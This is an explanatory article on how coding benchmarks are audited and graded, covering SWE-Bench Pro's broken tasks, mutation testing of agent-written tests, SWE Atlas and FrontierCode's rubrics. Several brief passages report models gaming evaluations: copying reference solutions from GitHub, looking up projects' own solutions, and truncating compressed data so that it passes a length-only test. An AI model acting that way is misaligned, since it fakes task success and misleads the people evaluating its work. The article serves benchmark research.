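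The researchers then disguised the repositories without changing the program's behaviour, for example by renaming Django's QuerySet to LedgerSuite. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks newer than the models, the same disguise made agents take more steps but did not lower their scores, so the renaming itself probably doesn't explain the drop. Some of the lost points may still reflect general familiarity with the projects, which is also useful to a working programmer.

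Memory helps most when a task is vague. If an issue says exactly what the code must do, a capable agent can solve it without having seen the answer, and remembering the fix mainly saves time. In the Pylint task, the issue doesn't give the name get_annotation, so an agent has to guess it or already know it. As models improve, more of them can solve the clear tasks, and more of the difference between their scores comes from vague ones. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

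### The same audit on SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted until July. OpenAI first ran an automatic filter that compared the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for the 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then examined in detail.

In the first review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inspected each repository, ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, so they could check whether nearby code answered a question the prompt left open. After several repetitions, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

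It sorted the faults into four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of one implementation, as in the Pylint task.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer, as in the SymPy task.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task in which the prompt asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

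The first, second and fourth faults make good patches fail, while low coverage lets bad ones pass. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement on the kind of fault, not on whether the task was broken. It also isn't corrected for chance, and engineers often chose several labels for one task, which makes overlap more likely. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark but only 4.1% in the agents' review.

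Only the flagged tasks received this detailed review. If the filter missed broken tasks among the other 445, the true total is higher. It probably missed weak tests more often than overly strict ones, because puzzling failures are easier to notice than wrong solutions that pass. Deng and colleagues had people check the tests when they built the benchmark, but only for relevance and for results that change from run to run, so a test could pass that check and still require a detail that nobody mentioned.

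OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

### What a score of 80.3% must include

The best score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 of 731. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. A model that solved every sound task would still need another 75 passes to reach 587, so at least 10 percentage points of its score come from broken tasks. The minimum depends on whose count is right:

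| Source of the estimate | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Minimum passes on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 (7.7 points) |
| OpenAI's round figure | 219 | 512 | 75 (10.3 points) |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 (14.4 points) |

The real number is probably higher, since no model is likely to solve every sound task. If the model solved 90% of the 512 sound tasks, it would need to pass about 126 of the broken ones, more than half.

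Weak tests can explain many of these passes, because low coverage makes a task easier to pass, but they can't explain all of them. The engineers counted about 69 tasks whose main fault was low coverage, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults. The agents counted 30 such tasks, which leaves at least 26 passes.

Lucky guesses could account for that remainder. A strict test rejects many good patches but may accept some, because an agent that follows a project's naming habits will sometimes choose the same name as the original developer. By the engineers' figures, guessing right on one in five of the other 180 broken tasks would be enough.

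A model can also pass by remembering the fix or finding it during the test. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied solutions from the project's history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

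The same subtraction gives a more suspicious result for SWE-bench Verified. Without the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, 418 of the 500 remain, or 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82. Weak tests explain little of this, because most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too strict or too broad. Guessing what the tests required on nearly three quarters of the tasks would take remarkable luck. Memorization is a more likely explanation, although newer models may infer more from the surrounding code than the reviewers thought possible.

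### Audits by other groups

Datacurve, a data company, published its comparison of SWE-Bench Pro with its own benchmark, DeepSWE, before OpenAI's second audit. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations on each three times, and asked a judge model whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve stood to benefit from this result, and 30 tasks is a small sample, but the high rate of wrong rejections fits OpenAI's findings.

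Two academic groups focused on wrong patches that pass the tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model add subtle mistakes to reference solutions without making them fail the original tests, then generated new tests to catch those mistakes. On SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed (2,184 of 11,041). On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, average scores fell by 16.5 points. That sample included only tasks that at least one agent had solved, so the drop would be smaller across the full benchmark.

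New tests can have the same fault as the old ones. Yu and colleagues checked the tests they had added by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 Verified tasks required details of the reference solution, so they corrected them. Some of the remaining rejections are still debatable. For example, 25 patches fail a new Django test in which the database password is a number instead of text. The code should probably handle a numeric password, but the request was about how Django passes the password to another program.

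In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by using one agent to write tests and another to check them. The first agent reads the prompt, looks for a requirement that a patch may have missed, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. The second agent then discards the test if it requires something the prompt doesn't. Of 4,487 attempts that had passed on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, 34.4% failed at least one of these tests.

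DeepSWE was also among the five. One of its tasks required compressed data to be smaller than an earlier version, but the test compared only the lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut off the end of the data until it was short enough, which left a file that no program could decompress. So Datacurve's figure of 0.3% may be too optimistic, although both studies rely on a model to decide what counts as wrong.

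### Scale AI's repaired version

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI released a repaired benchmark. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 66%. Of these 480 tasks, 212 had faults in the instructions or the tests. That is 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate of 30%, which they cite without disputing, although the categories differ. Another 247 had problems with the grading software or the test environment, such as scripts that ran out of memory, and the remaining 21 fit no category of defect.

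The most common of these faults, found in 141 tasks, was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions omitted. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions suggested keeping names as they were, and agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No configuration solved the original version. All five systems in the comparison solved the task after the engineers added a sentence about removing the ".app" ending.

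The engineers fixed incomplete instructions by adding the missing requirement, never by changing a test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a patch from the revised instructions alone. The repair counted only if that patch passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than running the reference solution again, because it shows that somebody can pass without knowing the original code. When the tests themselves were faulty, as in one task whose tests passed a cache that never stored anything, the engineers usually discarded the task.

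Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the remaining 642 tasks, with the internet blocked and each patch graded on a clean copy of the project. Many of the earlier failures therefore seem to have come from faults in the benchmark. But Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model memorized in training, and the fixes are older than the models. A near-perfect score also makes it hard to compare the best systems.

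Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without a published record of such audits. The record should include the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

### Better tests or a more flexible grader

One response to these findings is to write tests specifically for the eval instead of taking them from a pull request. DeepSWE does this for 113 new tasks. According to Epoch AI, each task has a handwritten grader that checks observable behaviour, and models are less likely to have seen the solutions because nobody has submitted them to the original projects. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests only documented behaviour, through an interface specified in the instructions, such as a command line or a file format. For a database program, the grader can run the same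 commands on the agent's version and on SQLite, a standard database, and compare the results.

For the Pylint task, such a test would run pyreverse on the example class and look for the type in the diagram, so the agent could give its helper function any name. But the user asked only for "something like" `a : String`, so a fair test would also have to accept `a : str`, and the test writer would have to anticipate that. The prompt could instead specify the exact output, but it would then be less like a request a developer would normally write.

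The other response is to let the grader adapt to the patch. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses the Google Books task from SWE-Bench Pro as its example of an over-specified prompt, which has 6,008 characters and about 39 names from the code. Its own prompts read like ordinary messages between colleagues. After the agent finishes, a second agent follows an expert's instructions to write tests that suit the submitted solution. The second agent could find out what the patch calls the Pylint helper and test it under that name. However, two agents may then face different tests for the same task, so a difference between their scores could come from the tests. The grading agent could also adapt too far and check what the patch does instead of what the user asked for.

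## Grading the tests an agent writes, 2024 to 2026

In the benchmarks described so far, the grader supplies the tests. SWE-bench gives an agent no credit for writing its own, and METR told its maintainers to ignore missing tests, although a maintainer would want them in normal work. In 2024, researchers also began to grade the tests that agents write.

An evaluator can grade a test by running it on code already known to be correct or faulty. A good test passes on correct code and fails on faulty code, so the evaluator needs at least one correct version of the program and at least one faulty version.

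### Coverage and mutation score

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of its branches that they run, such as the two outcomes of an "if". *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), a study of the test suites of popular agent software, reports both but adds a third measure, because coverage doesn't show whether the tests would detect a fault.

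This ten-line function calculates a shop's delivery fee. Delivery costs 5, or nothing for orders of 50 or more, and express delivery adds 10.

```
def delivery_fee(total, express):
    if total < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative total")
    if total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    else:
        fee = 5
    if express:
        fee = fee + 10
    return fee
```

The following test runs every line and takes every branch:

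```
def test_delivery_fee():
    delivery_fee(60, True)
    delivery_fee(20, False)
    try:
        delivery_fee(-1, False)
    except ValueError:
        pass
```

The test has 100% coverage, but it never checks whether a fee is correct. It would still pass if the function charged 1,000 for every order, and would fail only if the function crashed unexpectedly.

Mutation testing measures what coverage misses. The evaluator makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one deliberate bug, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make a test fail. Here are five mutants of the function and three versions of the test:

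| Bug | Test above | With the right answers for 60, 20 and −1 | Also with 50 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total < 0` becomes `total <= 0` | missed | missed | caught |
| The error for negative totals is gone | missed | caught | caught |
| `total >= 50` becomes `total > 50` | missed | missed | caught |
| `fee = 5` becomes `fee = 6` | missed | caught | caught |
| `fee + 10` becomes `fee - 10` | missed | caught | caught |
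| Mutation score | 0% | 60% | 100% |

All three versions have full coverage. The second misses the two boundary bugs because it never tests an order of exactly 50 or 0.

A test that always fails would "catch" every mutant, so *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counts a mutant as caught only if a test that passed on the unchanged code fails on the mutant. It also leaves out mutants too broken for the tests to load. Some mutants are impossible to catch because the change, such as `fee + 10` to `10 + fee`, has no effect on the result.

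*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compares three agents' tests with human ones:

| Author of the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 90.5% | 75.2% |
| Cursor | 87.5% | 64.7% |
| Codex | 75.5% | 54.6% |
| People | 73.0% | 56.6% |

Codex's tests covered slightly more code than the human tests but caught slightly fewer bugs. Claude had the highest scores, but it wrote 503 tests on average, compared with 58 for Codex. Neither measure accounts for the work of maintaining those tests.

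### SWT-Bench

In *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), the agent receives the same issue and pre-fix repository as in SWE-bench, but has to write tests that reproduce the problem instead of a patch that fixes it. The harness runs these tests before and after applying the reference solution.

Suppose the shop's function originally had `total > 50`, and a customer complained about paying 5 for delivery on an order of exactly 50. An agent might write any of these tests:

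| Test | Faulty code | Repaired code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee for 50 is 0 | fail | pass | reproduces the issue |
| The fee for 60 is 0 | pass | pass | correct but irrelevant |
| The fee for 50 is 1 | fail | fail | wrong |

An agent succeeds on a task if at least one of its tests fails on the faulty code and all of its tests pass on the repaired code.

The second measure is the share of changed lines that the new tests run, counting only executable lines that the reference solution removes or adds. The projects' existing tests already ran about 70% of the lines that the reference solutions would change, so a line counts as covered only if the new tests run it additional times. The test with an order of 60 would score 100% because it runs both the faulty comparison and the repaired one, but its result is the same for both.

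Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks because the reference solution itself did not reliably pass the developers' tests. They ran their experiments on 276 of the rest, mostly with GPT-4:

| Method | A test failed on the faulty code | Success | Changed lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 38.8% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| One prompt with a more forgiving edit format | 55.4% | 9.4% | 21.5% |
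| Libro, a system built for reproducing bugs | 60.1% | 14.1% | 23.8% |
| SWE-agent | 48.2% | 15.9% | 26.5% |
| SWE-agent, told to run its tests | 46.4% | 18.5% | 27.6% |
| The developers' own tests | 100% | 100% | 72.0% |

SWE-agent was designed for fixing bugs, but with changed instructions it did better than Libro at writing tests. SWE-agent's best version wrote at least one test that failed on the faulty code in 46.4% of tasks, but such a test passed after the repair in only 19.2% of tasks. So in most of the tasks where a test failed at first, the failure did not show that the test had found the bug.

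Writing a test and fixing the bug seemed to be separate skills. SWE-agent wrote tests that reproduced 44 issues and fixed 50, but only seven issues were in both groups, when about eight would be expected by chance. The tests still helped to select patches. Keeping only the patches that passed all of SWE-agent's own tests more than doubled the share of correct ones, to 47.8%, but it also discarded four fifths of the correct patches.

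These results are for 2024 models. The before-and-after comparison is still useful, but it requires a reference solution to run the agent's tests against.

### The reverse-classical check

FrontierCode includes a simpler version of this comparison. Its prompts contain the project's testing guidelines, which make clear that the agent should write tests. The harness runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they must fail. Cognition calls this check "reverse-classical" because a classical test has to pass, and treats their failure as evidence that the agent understood the problem well enough to test for it.

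The check rejects the test with an order of 60, which passes on the faulty function. It needs no judge and costs almost nothing. But a test can also fail on the original code for reasons unrelated to the bug:

```
from shop.fees import delivery_fee

def test_free_from_50():
    fee = delivery_fee(50, False)
    assert math.isclose(fee, 5)
```

This test expects the wrong fee, so it should pass on the faulty function. But the agent did not import Python's math module, so the test stops with an error before it compares anything. The harness records this error as a failure, so the test satisfies the check. Running the test on the repaired code as well would expose the missing import, which causes an error there too.

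When the task is to add a new function, running a test on the code before and after the change doesn't show whether the test checks anything. Cognition's example task is to write a C++ function called LOG_WARNING. Any test that calls it fails to compile against the original code because the function doesn't exist there. After the change, the test compiles and passes even if it checks nothing.

A stub solves this problem. The evaluator keeps the new function's name but replaces its body with code that does nothing. A test that checks the result now fails, while an empty test still passes. The table shows how three tests for log_event, the new function in the logging example, would do:

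| Test | Original code | Finished code | Stub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs a message and looks for it in the file | fail | pass | fail |
| Logs a message and checks nothing | fail | pass | pass |
| Uses a module it never imports | fail | fail | fail |

Only the first test has the right result in all three columns, but it would still accept the faulty patch C, as the hidden test in that example did.

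### SWE Atlas

Scale AI's SWE Atlas uses both stubs and a rubric to grade tests, as Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE Atlas*. The suite has 284 tasks from 18 open-source repositories: 124 questions about a codebase, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganizes code without changing what it does. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) describes the three kinds of task as parts of one process, in which a developer understands a system, checks its behaviour and maintains its structure.

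An agent often has to run the software to answer a question about it. One task concerns SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service that sometimes sends a reply to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the application, created two contacts with the same reply address and recorded misdirected replies. The rubric also required it to try an address that matched no contact. It didn't, so it failed the task. A judge model grades each answer against an average of 10.5 criteria, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, it would pass about 60% of the tasks.

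**Test writing.** The code in these tasks already works but lacks some tests, so there is no faulty original to run them on. The agent writes the tests and submits a list of them, called a manifest. It passes if it meets three conditions:

- A judge finds that the manifest describes the tests accurately.
- The listed tests pass on the working code and fail after a stub replaces the function under test.
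- A judge finds that the tests meet every compulsory criterion in the rubric.

One task comes from k6, a program that simulates many users to test how a website performs under heavy traffic. The simulated users share a fixed number of jobs, and if one user is slow, the others should take over some of its work. The compulsory criteria cover this behaviour and three other scenarios. The rubric also includes putting the test in the right directory and reusing the project's helper functions, but these criteria don't affect whether the agent passes.

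Another compulsory criterion is that the agent checks the slow user's exact job count "using assert.Equal". The instructions call for an exact count that follows the project's existing patterns, but don't name this function. A strict judge could reject an equally good test that made the comparison another way. OpenAI found the same problem in SWE-Bench Pro's hidden tests.

For refactoring tasks, the harness runs existing and hidden tests to check that behaviour has not changed. A judge then checks whether the agent reorganized the code and removed the old code. In another k6 task, the agent had to replace two methods with one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place. Its version also reran the same code on every call instead of reusing the first result, and a hidden test caught this.

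These are the shares of tasks passed, averaged over three attempts. The last column is the share of tasks that the agent passed on all three.

| Agent | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring | Overall | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 32.6% | 39.0% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 24.3% |
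| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 33.3% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.2% | 31.8% | 32.2% | 31.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 16.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% | 25.2% | 13.9% |

The overall difference between the first two models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, is smaller than the 3.3-point margin of error. Their order on test writing depends on the harness. With a minimal harness that offered only a command line, Opus 4.7 scored 43.3% and GPT-5.4 40.0%.

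The rubric lowered pass rates most in refactoring. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks, but with the rubric no agent passed half. In test writing, models passed the stub check about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they satisfied the rubric. Scale's judge mostly agreed with human graders, so judging errors probably don't explain all of these gaps.

Some tests failed even the stub check. In a task from paperless-ngx, a document manager, the stub replaced a function that processes incoming email with one that only returned 0. GPT-5.4 had tested the function on two messages that the function had already processed. The correct behaviour was to return 0 and leave both messages alone, which the stub did, so the stub passed the test. The reference tests used new messages and checked that the function marked them as read, moved them or deleted them.

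The scores above are from May 2026. Scale Labs later listed GPT-5.5 at 45.4% on the questions. According to *SWE Atlas*, Scale Labs changed the test-writing tasks in July because newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, had started looking up the projects' own solutions. It also doubled the step limit for some newer models, so later test-writing scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

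### Subtler bugs

A stub removes a function's entire behaviour, but most real bugs are much smaller. Raghavendra and colleagues describe their stub check as a coarse minimum requirement. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of 74 mutants for each of 165 command-line programs. Each mutant breaks a single requirement, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one test in the reference suite.

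The agent sees only a detailed specification and has to write a complete test suite for the program. In a separate experiment, the same agents wrote the program from the same specification. These are four of the six results:

| Agent | Its tests that pass on the correct program | Mutants caught | Reference tests that its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
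| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |

The agents understood the specification well enough to write a mostly correct program, but their tests missed roughly half or more of the mutants. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol experiment with the correct program raised its mutation score by only 0.4 points, so unclear instructions were not the main problem. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suite contains, while Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer.

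The missed bugs often involved combinations of inputs. One program, ast-grep, should accept several files, but a mutant ignored every file after the first. Sol tested the command with one file and missed the bug, whereas Opus used two. Opus missed a different mutant, which produced a script for the wrong command shell, because Opus's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands.

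A mutation score depends heavily on how researchers choose the mutants. Egashira and colleagues deliberately selected bugs that few tests would catch, and warn that these bugs may not resemble faults in real software. Their score of 55.5% for Opus 5 therefore doesn't contradict Claude's 75.2% in the comparison with human tests.

### Common faults in agents' tests

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, used a list of 28 bad habits to study agents that work in a command-line terminal. They took 13 from earlier research and wrote 15 themselves, several of which concern testing. A judge model read each agent's complete record of a task and marked which habits it found. The rates below are for two open models working normally on 36 difficult tasks, with examples based on the delivery function:

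| Fault | Example | K2-Horizon | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour left untested | No test of express delivery | 21% | 68% |
| Tests that cannot fail | Calling the function without checking the fee | 18% | 58% |
| Checking the format, not the value | Checking only that the fee is a number | 14% | 36% |
| Copying expected values from the code | Expecting 5 for an order of 50 because the faulty function returned 5 | 12% | 10% |
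| Trivial inputs | Trying only 20 and 60 | 4% | 7% |

The judge found tests that could not fail in 65% of Qwen3.6's failed attempts. Most of these tests were checks the agents made for themselves before submitting their work. The percentage is a share of attempts, not of individual tests, and it depends on the judge's reading of what the agent did.

Copying expected values is harder to detect when an agent writes the code and the test together. In one task, Qwen3.6 had to merge data from three sources and label conflicting values source_a, source_b and source_c. It labelled them a, b and c, then wrote a check that looked for those same labels. The check passed, and the agent submitted the work, which failed the benchmark's own test. A reverse-classical check would not have caught the mistake, because the agent's check would have failed on the original folder, which contained no merged data.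 Running the agent's check on someone else's correct solution would have exposed the mistake.

People write vacuous tests too. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, 13.6% of people's tests were vacuous, compared with 13.8% of Claude's and 7.9% of Codex's. A vacuous test here is apparently one that still passes when a stub replaces the code.

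## FrontierCode asks whether a maintainer would merge the patch, June to November 2026

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode on 8 June 2026. Its 150 tasks come from 36 open-source repositories, and developers who maintain those repositories wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. According to Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter article by a contributor to the project, the benchmark was partly a response to METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Its name comes from FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems on which leading models scored below 2% in late 2024.

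### Tasks written by maintainers

FrontierCode uses hand-picked tasks, whereas SWE-bench used a script to turn single pull requests into tasks. Some FrontierCode tasks combine the work of several pull requests or start from a freely written request. Cognition reports that each task took more than 40 hours of work, which comes to at least 6,000 hours for the whole set. Leading developers of Celery, a Python system for running background jobs, and of the chat program Mattermost helped create the benchmark.

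Each prompt has two parts. The first is a short description of the task, about a third as long as a SWE-Bench Pro prompt. The second contains the project's rules for testing, formatting and style, like the instructions many repositories now keep for coding agents in an AGENTS.md file. The agent has to work out everything else from the code, as a new human contributor would.

FrontierCode's prompts don't include the requirements and function names that SWE-Bench Pro adds to its own. Two good patches may therefore have different names, error messages and designs, so FrontierCode's grader has to accept both.

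Cognition also made the tasks difficult through their grading criteria rather than their size. The patches are smaller than those in DeepSWE, but the tasks are harder for agents.

### Six kinds of criteria

Each rubric can cover six aspects of a patch:

| Aspect | How the harness checks it | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: does the patch solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests, which a model may first adapt to the patch | All the tests pass |
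| Regressions: does it break existing code? | Runs a command | The command reports no error |
| Cleanliness: does it meet the project's build, formatting and style checks? | Runs a command | The command reports no error |
| Tests: do the agent's own tests capture the desired behaviour? | Runs them on the original code (the reverse-classical check) | The tests fail |
| Scope: does the patch change only what it needs to? | Compares the patch with set limits | The patch stays within them |
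| Code quality: does it follow the project's conventions and read well? | Gives a judge model the patch and a written question | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

Cognition prefers tests for anything a program can check, and uses judges for matters such as readability or whether the code follows a preferred design. A judge may also help with scope, for which there are three kinds of limit:

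- File limits list the files that an agent may change, must leave alone or must delete.
- Size limits cap the number of changed lines, the net growth of the code or the number of changed files.
- Semantic limits concern the place or nature of a change, such as whether it stays inside one function. A judge decides whether the patch respects them.

A file or size limit would catch the twelve reformatted files in patch D of the logging example. But a limit can also reject good work. If a maintainer's solution has 30 lines and the limit is 40, a clear and correct solution with 45 lines will fail.

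### Tests that adapt to the patch

Hidden tests have to call functions by name, but a short prompt may not specify those names. To solve this problem, Cognition built mutagent, a tool that uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the agent's code, so that names and wording match. The harness then runs the tests as usual.

In the Pylint task, for example, the hidden tests import a helper called get_annotation. If an agent had called its helper read_type_hint, one edit would be enough:

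```
before:  from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation
after:   from pylint.pyreverse.utils import read_type_hint as get_annotation
```

Python would now use the agent's function wherever the tests refer to get_annotation, as long as both functions take the same inputs and return the same kind of result.

Unlike the grading agent in Senior SWE-Bench, mutagent starts from existing tests and should change only their superficial details, which makes grading more uniform.

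Adapting a test to an agent's code requires recognizing which details are superficial. Suppose a test of a shop's delivery_fee function expects the error "negative total", and the agent's version reports "total must not be negative". Changing the expected text is harmless. But if the agent's function charges 5 for delivering an order of 50, which should be free, changing the expected fee from 0 to 5 would hide the bug. Editing the agent's code is riskier, because the edit might fix a bug before the tests run. Cognition describes these edits as surgical, but a count of how often they change a correct verdict would be better evidence.

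### Blocking criteria and the score

The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and decides whether it is blocking, meaning that failing it would stop a merge. Blocking criteria usually concern correctness, but they can also cover performance, scope or design. The others cover matters such as style, type safety and readability. Expressed as a share of the available points, the scoring rule is:

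```
score = 0                                           if any blocking criterion fails
score = weight of passed criteria / total weight    otherwise
```

Here are patches C and D from the logging example, with the same weights as before, but one criterion is now blocking. Patch C erases the log whenever a new message arrives. Patch D works but is untidy and has no test.

| Criterion | Weight | Blocking | Patch C | Patch D |
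|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages in succession both appear in the file | 5 | yes | fail | pass |
| The code follows the project's naming and formatting | 1 | no | pass | pass |
| The patch changes only files that the request concerns | 2 | no | pass | fail |
| The patch adds a test | 2 | no | pass | fail |
| Score | | | 0% | 60% |

The blocking criterion separates two patches that scored 50% and 60% on the weights alone. If the maintainer also made the scope criterion blocking, D would fall from 60% to zero. Raising that criterion's weight from 2 to 3 would lower D's score only to about 55%, so the choice of blocking criteria can affect a score much more than the choice of weights.

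Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every blocking criterion. On 30 June, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% on the full set of tasks. If both figures come from the same attempts, patches that passed earned on average 53.8 / 57.6 ≈ 93% of the available points. The model therefore lost less than four points to non-blocking criteria and nearly all the rest to blocking ones.

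### The LOG_WARNING task

Some of those blocking criteria concern design. Cognition's example task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must send them all through a new function, LOG_WARNING. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and print to standard error (the channel for error messages), even if the user has not asked for detailed output.

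Under the project's rules, new tests must use either GoogleTest or shell scripts that don't depend on Bash, and the agent has to register them in a particular file. The agent must also run the project's formatter and check that no changes remain.

Most of the work consists of finding the old warnings and replacing them. The difficulty comes from warnings that run over several lines. These two versions, with invented messages, print exactly the same text:

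```
accepted:
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may depend on them.\n";

refused:
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may depend on them.\n";
```

In C++, std::cerr is standard error, and LOG_WARNING currently writes there too, so the refused version works for now. If the maintainers later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of the message would go to the file and the second would still appear on the screen. Calling LOG_WARNING separately for each line would repeat the prefix, so the whole message has to go through one call.

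Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the refused version. The criterion is blocking, so its patches scored zero even when every warning looked right.

An ordinary test of the output gives the same result for both versions. A test could reveal the difference by replacing LOG_WARNING with a version that writes to a file, then checking whether the complete message arrives there. The design fault affects behaviour only after a future change of this kind, which few test authors would think to simulate, but a judge can see the fault by reading the patch.

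I think the criticism of the code is fair, but the score of zero is debatable. The prompt requires the new function for every warning message, which reasonably includes every line of a message. But a reviewer could explain the problem in one comment, and the agent could probably fix it in a minute. FrontierCode gives this patch the same score as one that prints no warnings. That score is appropriate for measuring whether a maintainer would merge the patch as submitted, but it shows little about how much work remains.

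### Cheating the rubric on purpose

Cognition argues that a rubric is harder to check than a set of tests. Tests sort patches into those that pass and those that fail, and a reviewer can look through each group for mistakes. With a rubric, two working patches can get different scores, so the reviewer also has to check that the better one scores higher.

Cognition therefore asks each author to write down the reason for every criterion and then test the rubric for both false positives and false negatives. To find false positives, the author tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete patch, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Devin looks for further tricks. In the logging example, the author would learn by submitting patch C that the hidden test needs a second message.

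To find false negatives, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, such as Patch B, which uses Python's logging library. If that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid.

The author then writes four more solutions, meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. If one that should get about 40% gets 90%, the rubric is missing a fault or giving it too little weight. An experienced contributor then reviews the task, often several times, before a Cognition researcher makes a final check. For a random sample of tasks, researchers also write their own solutions to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

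This process is more demanding than SWE-bench's main check, which was to run the tests on the old code and the reference solution. Its weakness is that the same person writes the rubric and most of the patches that test it. Someone who forgot that the shop's log must not contain card numbers would probably forget it again when writing a patch to cheat the rubric. Devin and the reviewers may notice what the author missed. Scale AI required an independent solution for every set of instructions it revised in SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition's researchers write one for only some of the tasks.

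The four solutions across the scale also depend on the opinions of the rubric's author. They can show that the rubric ranks patches as its author would, but another maintainer of the same project might rank them differently.

### What fell by 81%

Cognition makes two different claims about the result of this work in its launch post. It first reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Later, it claims 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", counting both false positives and false negatives as misclassifications.

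The difference is large. With Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro as a starting point, the two claims would mean:

| | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, by Datacurve's estimate | 8.5% | 24% |
| 81% fewer false positives | 1.6% | unknown |
| 81% fewer errors of each kind | 1.6% | 4.6% |

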